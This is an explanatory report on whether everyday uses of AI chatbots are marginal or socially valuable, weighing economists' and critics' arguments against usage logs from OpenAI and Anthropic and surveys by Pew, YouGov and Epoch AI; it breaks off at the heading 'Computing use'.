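# Are everyday uses of AI chatbots marginal or socially valuable?

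## What is the disagreement about?

An AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a general-purpose program that answers typed or spoken requests using a large language model, a statistical model of text that can produce new text. About half of American adults now use one, mostly for ordinary personal and office tasks. People disagree about whether these everyday uses have much social value. Some economists see a large benefit that official statistics miss, while critics of the industry see a convenience that doesn't justify the harm to other people.

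People use "marginal" to mean at least three different things, so a sceptic could call a chatbot's help marginal without contradicting the users who say it helped. For example, a job applicant might ask a chatbot to find the mistakes in a covering letter, a charity worker might upload a spreadsheet of donations and ask which donors gave last year but not this year, and a widower might chat in the evening about the news and his wife. All three would probably say that the chatbot helped.

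### What "marginal" can mean

In its plainest sense, "marginal" means that each use brings a small benefit, such as two fewer typos in an applicant's letter. It can also mean that the benefit is hardly larger than that of the *next-best alternative*, which is whatever the user would have done without the chatbot, such as searching the web, using a spell-checker, calling a friend or doing nothing. Some critics mean that the benefit, whatever its size, does not justify the harm to others.

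A use can be marginal in one of these ways and not in another. The charity worker may save only an hour, which is a small benefit. But if nobody at the charity knows how to compare two years of donations, there would have been no comparison without the chatbot, so the charity gains the comparison's full value. The widower's conversation, by contrast, could matter a great deal to him and still be no better than the phone call to his daughter that it replaced. If she would have liked the call, she is worse off without it.

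Using a chatbot to proofread a job application letter could be marginal or valuable. A spell-checker finds most typos, so for many applicants the chatbot adds little. But someone writing in a second language with nobody to ask would otherwise send the letter as it stands, and the proofreading might decide who gets an interview. That would be a large gain for the applicant but perhaps almost none for applicants as a group, since there is one job and somebody else would have got it.

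The writer Molly White makes all three claims about proofreading in *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* (2024). She had Claude check an issue of her newsletter and found it handy, counting five of the eight problems it listed as genuine errors. She also wrote that she didn't need generative AI for the job, because other proofreading tools work well and don't invent errors. She concluded that the benefits of AI tools in general "seem to pale in comparison to the costs", among them electricity and water use, badly paid data workers and lost jobs. These claims need separate evidence. Better models weaken her complaint about invented errors, which concerns the models of early 2024, but they don't address her concerns about resources and labor.

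### Private, social and public value

*Private value* is the benefit a user gets from using a chatbot. A *spillover* is a benefit or cost to anyone else, which economists call an *externality*. *Social value* is private value plus all benefits to other people, minus all costs to them. *Public value* is narrower and means an improvement in outcomes that a community cares about collectively, such as health, learning or the quality of public services. If ten million people each cook a slightly nicer dinner because a chatbot suggested a recipe, the social value may be considerable and the public value close to zero.

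For any one kind of use, the basic account looks like this:

**social value = number of uses × (result with the chatbot − result with the next-best alternative) − costs of providing it + net spillovers**

The "result" is the outcome's average value to the user, in money or another common unit. The costs of providing it include chips, electricity and staff. Subscription fees do not appear because they move money from the user to the company without changing the total. Net spillovers are benefits to others minus costs to others, so they can be negative.

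Some invented figures show how the parts interact. Suppose a million job applicants each have a chatbot proofread a letter. Each values the result at $5 and would have valued a spell-checker's result at $4, so the gain is $1 a letter, or $1 million in total. Providing the service costs 10 cents a letter, which leaves $900,000. Now suppose employers find polished letters harder to tell apart, and the extra time they spend costs them $1 a letter. The total falls to minus $100,000, although every applicant is better off than with the spell-checker. If the applicants would otherwise have had no help at all, the total is $3.9 million, even after the cost to employers.

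A small benefit per use is weak evidence that the total benefit is small, because the total also depends on the number of uses. The same is true of small downsides. Anyone who adds up the electricity used by a billion trivial requests must also add up the small benefits of those requests.

The next-best alternative is the hardest term to observe because it did not happen. It can also change as people adopt chatbots. If a town closes its advice office because residents can ask a chatbot, their next-best alternative gets worse and the chatbot looks more valuable. A fair account has to count the loss of the office against the chatbot.

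Lost work raises a similar problem. White asks whether she should use AI to proofread when she could pay a person, even if she never meant to hire one. Where a chatbot does replace a paid proofreader, the customer's saving and the proofreader's lost fee cancel out, leaving the value of whatever the proofreader does with the freed time. Economists tend to assume this value is substantial, while critics tend to doubt it. Critics also care who bears the loss, which the formula leaves out.

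### Who thinks what

The case that everyday uses are worth a lot comes mainly from economists. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, the Harvard economist David Deming and their co-authors studied what people send to ChatGPT. They point out that most economic analysis of AI looks at paid work, and argue that the impact outside work is "on a similar scale and possibly larger" (quoted by Michael Strain in National Review, 2025). They are referring to *home production*, the unpaid useful work that people do for themselves and their households, which gross domestic product (GDP) leaves out. However, messages alone don't show how much the help people asked for was worth.

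Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis try to measure what chatbots are worth to users by asking what they would need to be paid to go without them. Most people pay little or nothing for a chatbot, so market transactions capture little of its value to them. In a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), they explain that GDP misses the gain because most of it goes to users rather than the firms that run the chatbots. For example, GDP includes what an applicant pays an editor for proofreading, but not the same help from a free chatbot.

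This approach measures private value, added up over users. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) write that "the social value of generative AI is substantial", but also that theirs is "not a full welfare analysis". It leaves out company profits and externalities such as digital addiction, the loss or gain of expertise and changes in the rate of scientific discovery. Critics worry about much the same externalities, so the two camps may disagree less about the chatbot's worth to its user than their tone suggests. Some of the optimists also have a stake in the answer, which is a good reason to examine their methods closely but does not make them wrong. Chatterji works for OpenAI, and Brynjolfsson, as The Decoder points out, co-founded a company that helps businesses introduce AI.

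Among the critics, the linguist Emily Bender discusses the case most like the applicant's. In a newsletter post, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, which the National Education Policy Center republished, she recalls meeting someone whose relatives draft rough work emails, have ChatGPT polish them and check the result before sending. Bender accepts that the relatives have a real need, but argues that they give up the chance to learn the skill or turn to a colleague, that readers find it harder to follow a conversation when everyone writes in the same voice, and that each request uses energy. In the terms above, she thinks the next-best alternative is better than it looks and the spillovers are negative. She persuaded another person, who generated pictures for a role-playing game, that each use strengthens the case for training another model and building another data centre. The strength of that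 argument depends on how closely companies' building plans follow everyday use, and each user's share of the responsibility is as tiny as their benefit.

Bender goes much further with the sociologist Alex Hanna in *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of their book *The AI Con*. They argue that in tutoring, medicine and legal help "it's not the words that matter, but the actual thought that goes into them". They expect chatbots to serve as an excuse for cutting social services, leaving real professionals for the powerful and an imitation for everyone else. User satisfaction would not refute this claim about public value, because people may be grateful for a poor substitute once the better service has gone. According to GeekWire, Bender and Hanna also contend that the largest gains go to businesses, including those that sell the software. Brynjolfsson and Collis say the opposite. Evidence on users'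 gains and companies' revenues can help settle the factual part of that conflict.

Other critics object more to the form AI has taken than to AI itself. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, acknowledge "legitimate benefits" but argue that the industry's turn to all-purpose chatbots contributes to deskilling, makes knowledge more uniform, displaces workers and increases environmental harm. They compare chatbots with other AI systems that companies might have built, including more specialised ones. This is a tougher standard than a comparison with the applicant's spell-checker, because a chatbot could be better than every tool available to its users and still be worse than what the same money might have produced.

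A 2025 essay in The Cut, which Belshaw quotes at length in *On AI leisuretime 'dependence'*, presents everyday use as a retreat. It describes a "pivot to leisure" by an industry that had promised an "Intelligence Age" with cures for cancer and an end to climate change. Having failed at serious work, the essay argues, the companies are "happy to settle for making us dependent" on their products in our free time. The essay judged what AI could do by the systems of 2025, and that judgement has not aged well. Its conclusion would not follow even if the judgement were right, because the worth of a recipe or a polished letter does not depend on whether some other system cures cancer. Belshaw's own view is mixed. He finds chatbots' advice about human relationships generic, but he also describes how, after roofers urged him to spend thousands of pounds on a new roof, the chatbot Perplexity suggested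 that the "leak" might be condensation linked to a new heat pump.

In her essay, White asks whether people want to be doing these tasks at all, which is a more awkward question for the optimists. She suggests that if one person uses AI to write an email and the recipient uses AI to read it, perhaps they could drop the email. Saving an hour on a report that nobody reads helps the person who has to write it, but dropping the report would save more time.

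The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a position between these camps. They would place themselves far from scepticism, since they compare AI to electricity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into a product, individuals learn to use it, and organisations and laws change to take advantage of it. Hundreds of millions of people can get access to a chatbot overnight, but the last stage may take decades. They write that "Deployment is not diffusion", since diffusion depends on how many people actually use a capability, for how long and for what.

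Two of their observations apply to everyday tasks. They repeatedly find that AI speeds up parts of a job that were not holding it back, because earlier software had already done much of that work, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the real bottleneck in place. The charity worker may get a list of lapsed donors in two minutes instead of an afternoon, but then wait a month for the trustees to approve a mailing. They also argue that in very competitive fields, such as legal services and scientific research, productivity gains feed an arms race and never benefit society. The argument seems to apply to covering letters too. On this view, the value of a use depends on more than the chatbot, and a use that is marginal today might be valuable in an organisation that had changed how it works.

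At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, set a test for his own industry. He said that "we will quickly lose even the social permission" to spend scarce energy on generating tokens, the fragments of text that language models produce, if those tokens are not improving health, education, public sector efficiency and the competitiveness of businesses large and small (Digital Watch, *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft*, 2026). Almost everything on that list is public value. The test is stricter than the economists' measure, because a company could have a billion satisfied users and still fail it. Yet his example of success was an everyday use by a farmer in rural India, who got help with farm subsidy applications in a local language.

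### Why the answer matters

Governments and investors are already acting on guesses about the value of everyday chatbot use. The US Senate's banking committee heard evidence on the question in June 2026, when Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, testified at a hearing on AI and affordability. If everyday use mainly affects the user, a government has little to do beyond keeping users informed and protecting them from fraud, but large effects on other people would give it a reason to tax, subsidise or regulate particular uses. The energy chatbots use also makes this a local question. Bender praises community organisers in Tucson, Arizona, for blocking a proposed data centre linked to Amazon, and whether they were right depends partly on what people would have used it for. Investors are concerned more narrowly with whether AI will make money. *Satya Nadella's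 biggest AI bubble warning yet* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Nadella told the Davos audience that a "telltale sign" of a bubble would be if people talked only about technology firms. The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026) adds his condition that use must spread beyond big technology companies and wealthy economies. Even if it does, everyday use could be socially valuable but a poor investment, because people who get a great deal from a chatbot may pay nothing for it.

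## What do people use chatbots for?

The value of everyday chatbot use depends partly on what people do with chatbots and how often. The evidence comes from surveys and *usage logs*, which are companies' records of real conversations. A program sorts these conversations into categories so that nobody has to read them. Both sources suggest that people mostly want information, advice and help with writing, and that most use takes place outside paid work. But they can give very different figures for the same activity, partly because logs count messages and surveys count people.

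### How companies turn conversations into statistics

OpenAI publishes figures from ChatGPT's logs in a dataset called Signals. Version 3.0, released on October 26, 2026, covers the 27 months from July 2024 to September 2026. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines all 24 of its spreadsheets and the notes on method. For each month, OpenAI sampled one million messages from adults with consumer accounts. A message is a single prompt, so someone who prompts ChatGPT ten times while working on one letter sends ten messages.

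Following instructions that OpenAI has published, a large language model gives each message one of 23 labels, such as translation or fiction, which OpenAI groups into seven topics. The model also classifies each message as work-related or not. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) also divides messages by intent. "Asking" means seeking information, "doing" means wanting ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task, and "expressing" means sharing a view or feeling without wanting information or action.

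The instructions come from a 2025 study by OpenAI and university economists. The researchers also gave the model up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because a message like "make it shorter" means little alone. The model had no information about the user's job. The researchers compared its labels with human judgements on a public collection of chatbot conversations, but a label can reflect only the text, not the user's reason for typing it.

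This limits what we can learn from the logs about the three people in the earlier examples. The job applicant's request to find mistakes in a letter clearly counts as writing. The charity worker's question about donors counts as technical help, which includes data analysis, but it may be classed as personal if nothing in the text suggests it is for a job. The widower's chats about the news may look like requests for information.

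OpenAI's sample excludes, among others, organisations' accounts and people who have deleted their accounts or opted out of letting the company train models on their data. It also excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision). The company acknowledges that the figures probably understate business and technical use.

### What people ask ChatGPT for

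Over the 27 months, practical guidance overtook writing as the largest topic, and work-related messages fell from half of the total to a third. Rijo took the figures below from the files.

| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help (programming, maths, data analysis) | 13.5% | 4.6% |
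| Work-related messages, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

The largest topic in every month since March 2025 has been practical guidance, which covers how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and questions about health and fitness. Looking things up accounts for about a fifth of messages, roughly the same share as writing, according to *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026).

These are *message shares*, or percentages of all messages, so they can fall while the number of messages rises. Writing's share fell by a factor of 1.6 (from 34.1% to 21.4%), so people sent fewer writing requests only if total messages grew by less than that. The 2025 study's figures imply that the total grew almost sixfold between June 2024 and June 2025 alone. Writing requests therefore probably increased, but other uses grew faster. Requests for technical help probably increased too, even though their share fell by a factor of 2.9.

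Part of the shift comes from changes in who uses ChatGPT. Users with typically feminine first names sent 42.2% of messages in July 2024 and 51.8% in September 2026. The share sent by adults under 25 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%, while the share sent by people aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%. But the 2025 study found that more than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use came from changes within groups of people who had signed up at the same time, so new users cannot account for all of the shift.

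The fall in technical help is harder to interpret. Programmers may have moved to Codex and similar agents, which the sample leaves out, so some of the fall may reflect a switch of tools rather than a change in what people want. The same is true of work use in general. If the charity buys ChatGPT accounts for its staff, the charity worker's questions drop out of the figures even if she asks more of them.

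### Why OpenAI's figures do not match its earlier study

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% in mid-2024 to more than 70% a year later. The labelling instructions come from this study, which drew on 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. In Signals, the non-work share was 48.4% in July 2024 and still only 67.8% in September 2026.

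The two series already differ by almost five points at the start, when they are only about a month apart, which suggests a difference in method. Together they are therefore weak evidence that personal use peaked in 2025 and has since fallen. That could still have happened, because many people took up chatbots at work in that period.

The instructions are the same, so the most likely causes of the mismatch are differences in the sample and in the model that labels the messages. Version 3.0 includes only accounts with a declared age of at least 18, which may exclude some accounts that the earlier study counted, and two models can label the same message differently. The mismatch extends beyond work to information seeking, which Southern reports has risen less in the new data than in OpenAI's earlier figures.

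The non-work share rises by nearly 20 points within each series, so the move towards personal use looks solid, although the exact level of personal use looks less certain. A difference of a few points between releases is too small to read much into.

### What people ask Claude for

Claude's users are a smaller and more technical group. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 6% of American adults use Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. *Learning curves*, a report by Claude's maker, Anthropic (2026), counts whole conversations rather than single messages. In one week of February 2026, 42% of conversations on Claude's consumer website were personal and 12% were coursework, which leaves about 46% for work. Three months earlier, personal use was 35% and coursework was 19%, so the share for work hardly changed. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to students'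 winter holidays, and says that growing sign-ups around February brought in more casual users.

Tasks from computing and mathematical jobs made up 35% of these conversations, while technical help made up 4.6% of ChatGPT use. The comparison is rough because the two companies define their categories differently, but the gap is wide enough to show that one company's logs cannot represent chatbot use as a whole.

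The companies' findings also differ on how use changes with experience. In the ChatGPT study, the share of non-work messages rose the longer people used the chatbot. Among Claude users, personal matters made up 38% of conversations for people who had signed up a year earlier, compared with 44% for the newest users. But Anthropic compared different people at one point in time, and its early adopters included many programmers, so the difference does not show that anyone's personal use declined.

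For a later report, Anthropic sampled conversations continuously through the spring of 2026. Personal use was around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and people sought advice about sleep at around 5 a.m. On April 14, the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The match with dinner time and the tax calendar is evidence that the automatic labels are not mostly noise.

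The same report classifies conversations by what the user got from them. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). In work conversations, documents and reports were the most common output (20%), ahead of explanations (9%) and email drafts (7%). In personal conversations, explanations made up 25% and recommendations 22%, while only 6% produced a document. Coursework was similar to work in its share of documents and reports (21%), but explanations were almost as common (20%).

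People's use of ChatGPT differs in a similar way between work and personal time. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something at work as outside it. In their own time they mostly ask questions. Some uses are split almost evenly between the two. Of the Claude conversations that produced a translation, 42% were for work and 44% were personal.

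### What people tell pollsters

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 49% use chatbots, including 24% who use them every day. The 2024 figure was 33%, but Pew then asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard of them. It now asks whether people "ever use" one. The new wording should exclude people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so the true increase may be larger than 16 points.

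Among chatbot users surveyed by Pew Research Center, 86% use chatbots to search for information, 42% to get medical advice, 40% to get diet and fitness information and 27% to get news. Among users with paid work, 63% use them for tasks at work. Pew showed the list of purposes only to people who said they use chatbots, and the published percentages for all adults count everyone else as a "no". The exact questions are in Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026).

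The survey also asked non-users why they don't use chatbots. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60% of them, worry about personal information for 54% and distrust of the answers for 45%. Only 29% said that not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason.

In April, the polling company YouGov asked 1,082 adult citizens about 23 uses, showing each person a random 15. The table compares results from YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) and the Pew survey on similar questions.

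| Use | Pew Research Center: adults who use chatbots for this | YouGov: adult citizens who have ever used AI for this |
|---|---|---|
| Looking something up | 42% | 60% |
| Fun | 25% | 35% |
| Images | 24% (includes video) | 31% |
| Medical or health advice | 20% | 30% |
| Tasks at work | about 22% | 29% |
| Emotional support or personal advice | 10% | 25% |
| Companionship | 4% | 14% |

Pew's figure for work use is 38% of employed adults. Since 59% of its respondents had paid work, that is about 22% of all adults.

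Pew's list doesn't include writing, one of the most common uses in the logs. In YouGov's poll, 24% said they had used AI to draft or proofread something and 20% to write an email. But when the same respondents were asked later in the poll how often they use AI tools "to help you write", 41% said at least rarely. This figure seems to be higher because "help you write" covers more than drafting. Of those who use AI in their writing, 51% have used it for research, 51% for ideas, 45% to reword sentences and 32% to revise whole documents. 14% have sent whole documents or messages that AI wrote without editing them.

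YouGov also asked about many small tasks that people might call marginal. A quarter of respondents had used AI for recipes or cooking advice, 30% for product recommendations, 30% for summaries and 26% for translation. Only 11% had used it for coding.

The research group Epoch AI has run several polls with the pollster Ipsos that ask about the recent past instead of habits in general. In March 2026, 50% of adults had used an AI service in the past week, according to Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026). Ipsos' *Topline & Methodology* (2026) reports that even on their busiest day of the week, 62% of users had used AI for only one or two quick tasks, while 6% had used it heavily. Among employed users, 46% had used it mostly for personal matters, 26% mostly for work and 25% about equally for both.

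The July poll asked workers about tasks that they or their team used to hand to a colleague or contractor. One in five said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one such task. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports that data analysis was the most common of the ten tasks, at 7.1% of workers. Data analysis is a small and shrinking part of ChatGPT's consumer logs, so the charity worker would look unusual in the logs but fairly typical in the poll. Both sources could be right, since an office worker may well do this kind of task through an employer's account rather than a personal one.

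These polls don't make clear whether use is growing. In Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025), from the previous winter, 60% of respondents (3,382 of 5,660, before weighting) had used AI in the past week. That poll had a different pollster and aimed to represent registered voters, so the 50% in March does not mean that use fell. In May, SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) put past-week use at 65%. Some of the difference between these polls may come from how pollsters count AI built into other products. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes a follow-up question for people who said they used services such as Gemini or Copilot, to check how they had accessed them.

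In October, Epoch AI started a monthly series based on a fixed set of questions, with 2,015 adults in the first round. It replaced "past week" with "past 7 days". Even this change could affect the answers, because some people take "past week" to mean since Monday. Epoch AI also changed the top answer for days of use to "5 or more days", and asked a single question about who pays for the AI services people use at work instead of one about each service. It warns against assuming that the new figures are comparable with those from March and July.

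### Is companionship 2%, 4% or 14%?

Estimates differ most for companionship. In YouGov's survey, 14% of adults have used AI for it, which amounts to more than 30 million Americans. Other sources suggest it is a niche habit. In Pew Research Center's survey, 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that in the 2025 study of ChatGPT messages, 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% were games or role play.

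The gap between the polls is too large to be due to chance. YouGov asked 697 people this question, which gives a margin of error of about three and a half points after allowing for weighting. But the polls worded their questions differently. Pew asked "Do you ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" and listed "For companionship" among the purposes. YouGov asked "Have you ever used AI to do the following?" and listed "Engage in conversation for companionship". Someone who chatted with a bot for companionship on a single evening in 2023 should say no to Pew and yes to YouGov. "AI" is also broader than "chatbots" and might include a smart speaker.

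The pollsters also recruit respondents differently. Pew uses a probability panel, picking addresses at random and inviting people who live there. YouGov uses an opt-in panel of people who signed up to take surveys, then weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on age, race, education, past votes and other traits. People who volunteer for online surveys may be keener on new technology than others of the same age and education, and weighting cannot fully correct for that.

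In the table's other rows (looking things up, fun, images, health and work), YouGov's figure is 1.3 to 1.5 times Pew's. Differences that affect every row, such as the "have you ever" wording and the type of panel, seem to account for about that much. They would raise Pew's 4% for companionship to roughly 6%, so most of that gap must come from something that affects companionship more than the other uses.

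Careless answers are one possible explanation, because they inflate rare behaviours most. If 5% of a panel clicked "yes" to everything, a true figure of 42% would rise only to 45%, but a true figure of 4% would more than double, to 9%. Ipsos guards against this in Epoch AI's October poll by including a made-up AI service and removing anyone who claims to use it. The problem seems small in YouGov's poll, though. Only 1% of respondents said that they already had a deep emotional bond with a chatbot, and 1% said that they had a romantic relationship with one. If many people were clicking the most striking answer, these figures should be higher.

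That leaves the wording as the most likely explanation. People may "engage in conversation" with a chatbot out of curiosity, while "for companionship" alone suggests a need. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models* (2025) also supports this explanation. It reports that 9% of users gave social encounters "like casual conversation and companionship" as their *main* purpose. Pew found a year later that only 8% of users *ever* use chatbots for companionship. Fewer people should have companionship as their main purpose than ever use chatbots for it, and both surveys used probability panels, so the mention of casual conversation probably explains the older survey's higher figure. However, that survey had only 500 respondents and a margin of error of about five points.

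Pew's 8% is a share of users and the logs' 2% is a share of messages, so both figures could describe the same behaviour. Suppose 1,000 users each send 100 messages a month, and 80 of them (8%) use the chatbot for companionship. If a quarter of those 80 users' messages are for companionship, that makes 2,000 messages, or 2% of the total of 100,000.

They may not, because the categories don't match. A question about how to handle a divorce counts as relationships and personal reflection, even though the person may want advice and not company, while the widower who chats about the news for company probably isn't counted. ChatGPT's logs also leave out specialised companion services such as Character.ai, which 3% of adults in Pew's survey use. The 1.9% dates from 2025, and Rijo finds that people now use ChatGPT more for chatting than they did two years earlier.

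Pew's 4% is the best of these estimates of the share of Americans who now turn to chatbots for company. YouGov's figure is better read as the share who have ever tried it, loosely defined. The share of messages is better for estimating things like how much of ChatGPT's electricity goes to companionship, though only roughly, because some messages take far more computing than others.

### What the figures leave out

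Both methods miss some AI use because people don't think of it as using a chatbot. In Pew Research Center's survey, 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, while 49% use chatbots. So at least 11% of adults read these summaries without counting themselves as chatbot users. Someone who clicks a button in a word processor to tidy a paragraph may not think of that as using a chatbot either, and the request will not appear in ChatGPT's consumer logs.

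OpenAI's consumer figures exclude use through an employer's account, though the company publishes separate data on organisations. Surveys include these workers, but often use categories as broad as "tasks at work", which could mean fixing a typo or planning a budget. OpenAI's sample also excludes people who opt out of data sharing. If they opt out because they discuss their health or their marriage, the logs will understate the most private uses. Surveys may understate these uses too, since people may not want to tell a pollster about them.

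Coding agents also make the number of messages a less reliable measure of the amount of work. Anthropic found that a typical chat conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth. When people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for the same purpose, the typical session contains a single human prompt. A count of messages would give the post written in chat 13 times the weight of the one written with Claude Code. As agents take over longer tasks, everyday chat could make up a growing share of messages even if people were relying on AI more and more for serious work.

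The companies that publish the logs also sell the product, and this affects how they present the data. OpenAI titled its release of the October data *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), although the work share it reported had fallen from 51.6% to 32.2%. The title is defensible because the number of work messages has probably grown. In August, the company wrote that AI "is moving from something people ask to something they put to work". It cited the statistic that people are more than twice as likely to give ChatGPT a task at work as elsewhere, but this compares two settings and doesn't measure change over time.

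The numbers may still be right. A company that wanted to flatter itself would be unlikely to publish a steep fall in the share of work use, and a journalist could find the fall because OpenAI released the files and the labelling instructions. But outsiders cannot draw their own sample or check the labels against the messages, and there are good privacy reasons for not letting them.

The largest gap in the evidence is whether the answers helped. Anthropic reports a success rate for conversations, but it relies on Claude's own assessment. That may detect when a user gives up in frustration, but not when an applicant is pleased with a letter that later puts off an employer. In a Pew Research Center poll, 61% of chatbot users said that chatbots help their productivity and 58% that they help them stay informed, while no more than one in ten said that chatbots hurt either. These are general impressions,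 and Pew did not ask how users would have managed with a search engine, a colleague or no help.

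## Can trivial uses be told apart from consequential ones?

The usage figures show what people ask chatbots to do, but not how much depends on the answer. A use is *consequential* if a good or bad answer could make a large difference to somebody's health, money, freedom or safety. It is *trivial* if almost nothing would change either way. A use can be consequential and still marginal. For example, the right dose of a painkiller matters a lot, but a chatbot adds little by giving it, because the leaflet in the box gives the same dose.

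Researchers and regulators have tried to separate trivial uses from consequential ones by topic, by purpose, by the wage a task would normally earn or the working time it would normally take, and by the harm a wrong answer could do. Users also have their own views about what matters.

### Topic and purpose

Topic is the easiest distinction to measure, because a program can usually recognise what a request is about. But it is crude, because "health" covers questions about both stretching after a run and chest pain, and a recipe stops being trivial when the cook is feeding a child with a nut allergy. A health question picked at random is more likely to matter than a request for a film recommendation, so topic can show where serious cases are likely, but not whether a particular request is serious.

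Whether a use is for work or private life is a poor guide to how consequential it is, though many people would draw the line there. Anthropic found that at weekends, conversations with Claude shift from business correspondence, marketing copy and slide decks towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice, which don't seem more trivial. Work also includes cold sales emails, which made up about one in 200 requests in Anthropic's November 2025 data from businesses and developers that had connected Claude to their own software. The split between work and personal use is better suited to forecasting effects on jobs.

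### Anthropic's "economic primitives"

In January 2026, Anthropic introduced five "economic primitives", simple measures that researchers can combine. It produced them by having Claude answer the same questions about each of roughly a million anonymised conversations.

The five measures are task complexity, skill level, purpose, autonomy and success. Complexity is mainly the time a competent professional would need without AI. Skill level covers the schooling someone would need to understand the prompt and the reply, and whether the user could have done the task alone. Purpose is work, coursework or personal. Autonomy is how far the user leaves decisions to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. Asking Claude to translate a paragraph into French, for example, delegates the whole task but leaves Claude very few decisions. Success is Claude's own assessment of whether it completed the task.

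Anthropic illustrates the measures with two groups of conversations, one about software and one about "personal life management", which covers everyday tasks.

| Claude's estimate | All conversations | Software development | Personal life management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time a professional would need | 3.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.8 hours |
| User could have done it alone | 88% | 82% | 96% |
| Schooling needed to understand the prompt | 12.2 years | 13.8 years | 9.1 years |
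| For work | 46% | 64% | 17% |
| Autonomy (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Successful | 67% | 61% | 78% |

Neither the simplicity of a task nor the user's ability to do it alone reliably separates trivial uses from serious ones. Everyday tasks are shorter and simpler, and users could nearly always have managed without help, but they might not have done so. Someone who could have phoned a pharmacy, for example, might not have bothered. Simplicity is also a poor guide to whether people need the help. Anthropic found that between November 2025 and February 2026, as casual use grew, prompts became slightly simpler, yet Claude rated users as slightly less able to do the tasks without AI.

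The ratings are also rough. Anthropic's researchers compared them with a human researcher's judgements on a small set of conversations that users had submitted with feedback, and discarded the measures that matched poorly. They describe the rest as "directionally accurate" and warn against treating any of them as exact. The ratings are good enough to compare large groups of conversations, but not to decide whether a particular conversation was trivial.

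A bigger problem is that none of the five accounts for what happens if the answer is wrong. Claude rated 22% of the conversations about personal life management as unsuccessful, or about 5,800 in the sample. The ratings don't show whether a failure led to a dull party menu or a missed deadline for a benefit claim.

### Wages and working time

Anthropic estimates a task's value by matching conversations to O*NET, a US database of the tasks that make up each occupation, and looking up the average hourly wage of people who do the matching task. By this measure, Anthropic found that the average task on Claude's consumer website fell in value from $49.3 to $47.9 an hour. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, dates the two figures to January 2025 and February 2026 and gives the average US wage as $37.3 an hour.

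The fall of 3% is small, and Anthropic attributes it mostly to growth in simple factual questions, such as sports results and the weather, and to programming work moving from the website to the company's interface for developers. The average on that interface had reached $50.7 by February 2026, according to PPC Land.

Wages are a poor measure of anything people do unpaid. Suppose a woman who looks after her father without pay asks a chatbot whether he can take an antihistamine with his heart tablets. Her question would probably be classed as personal, along with a question about last night's football score. Matching the question to an occupation doesn't solve the problem. A program might match it to the work of a pharmacist or of a care assistant, who earns much less, and neither wage depends on what could happen to her father. Anthropic's study of how wages relate to computing use left out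 personal conversations altogether, so it would have excluded her question.

The time a task would take helps somewhat in telling trivial uses from consequential ones. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) multiplied the time a professional would need by the wage for the work. The average management task came to $133, the average legal task to $119 and the average food preparation task to $8. That may be a fair price for planning a menu, but the method gives the same figure when a guest has a nut allergy and a mistake could cause serious harm.

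This method also prices each task as if the user would otherwise have hired someone. In Anthropic's 2026 survey of about 9,700 fairly regular Claude users, only 27% reported saving money on services they would otherwise have had to buy. For everyone else, a professional's fee may be very different from the value of the help.

The time estimates come from Claude. Anthropic checked them against 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their working time, but not against tasks like recipes or letters. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times, where 1 would mean putting every task in the right order, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. That is respectable, since Claude had only the title and description of each task. But Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, so its estimates tend to understate the difference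 between small jobs and big ones.

The averages also vary with the method. The 2025 study put the typical task at 1.4 hours and the January 2026 report put it at 3.1 hours, likely because the earlier study used the median for each kind of task, which gave less weight to a few very long conversations.

Even perfect estimates of task size would miss some consequential uses. To explain why it measures the size of tasks as well as counting them, Anthropic gives the example of a developer who, with Claude's help, makes nine minor updates to documentation and one critical change to infrastructure in a day. But the critical change could be a single line that takes two minutes to write.

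### Computing use

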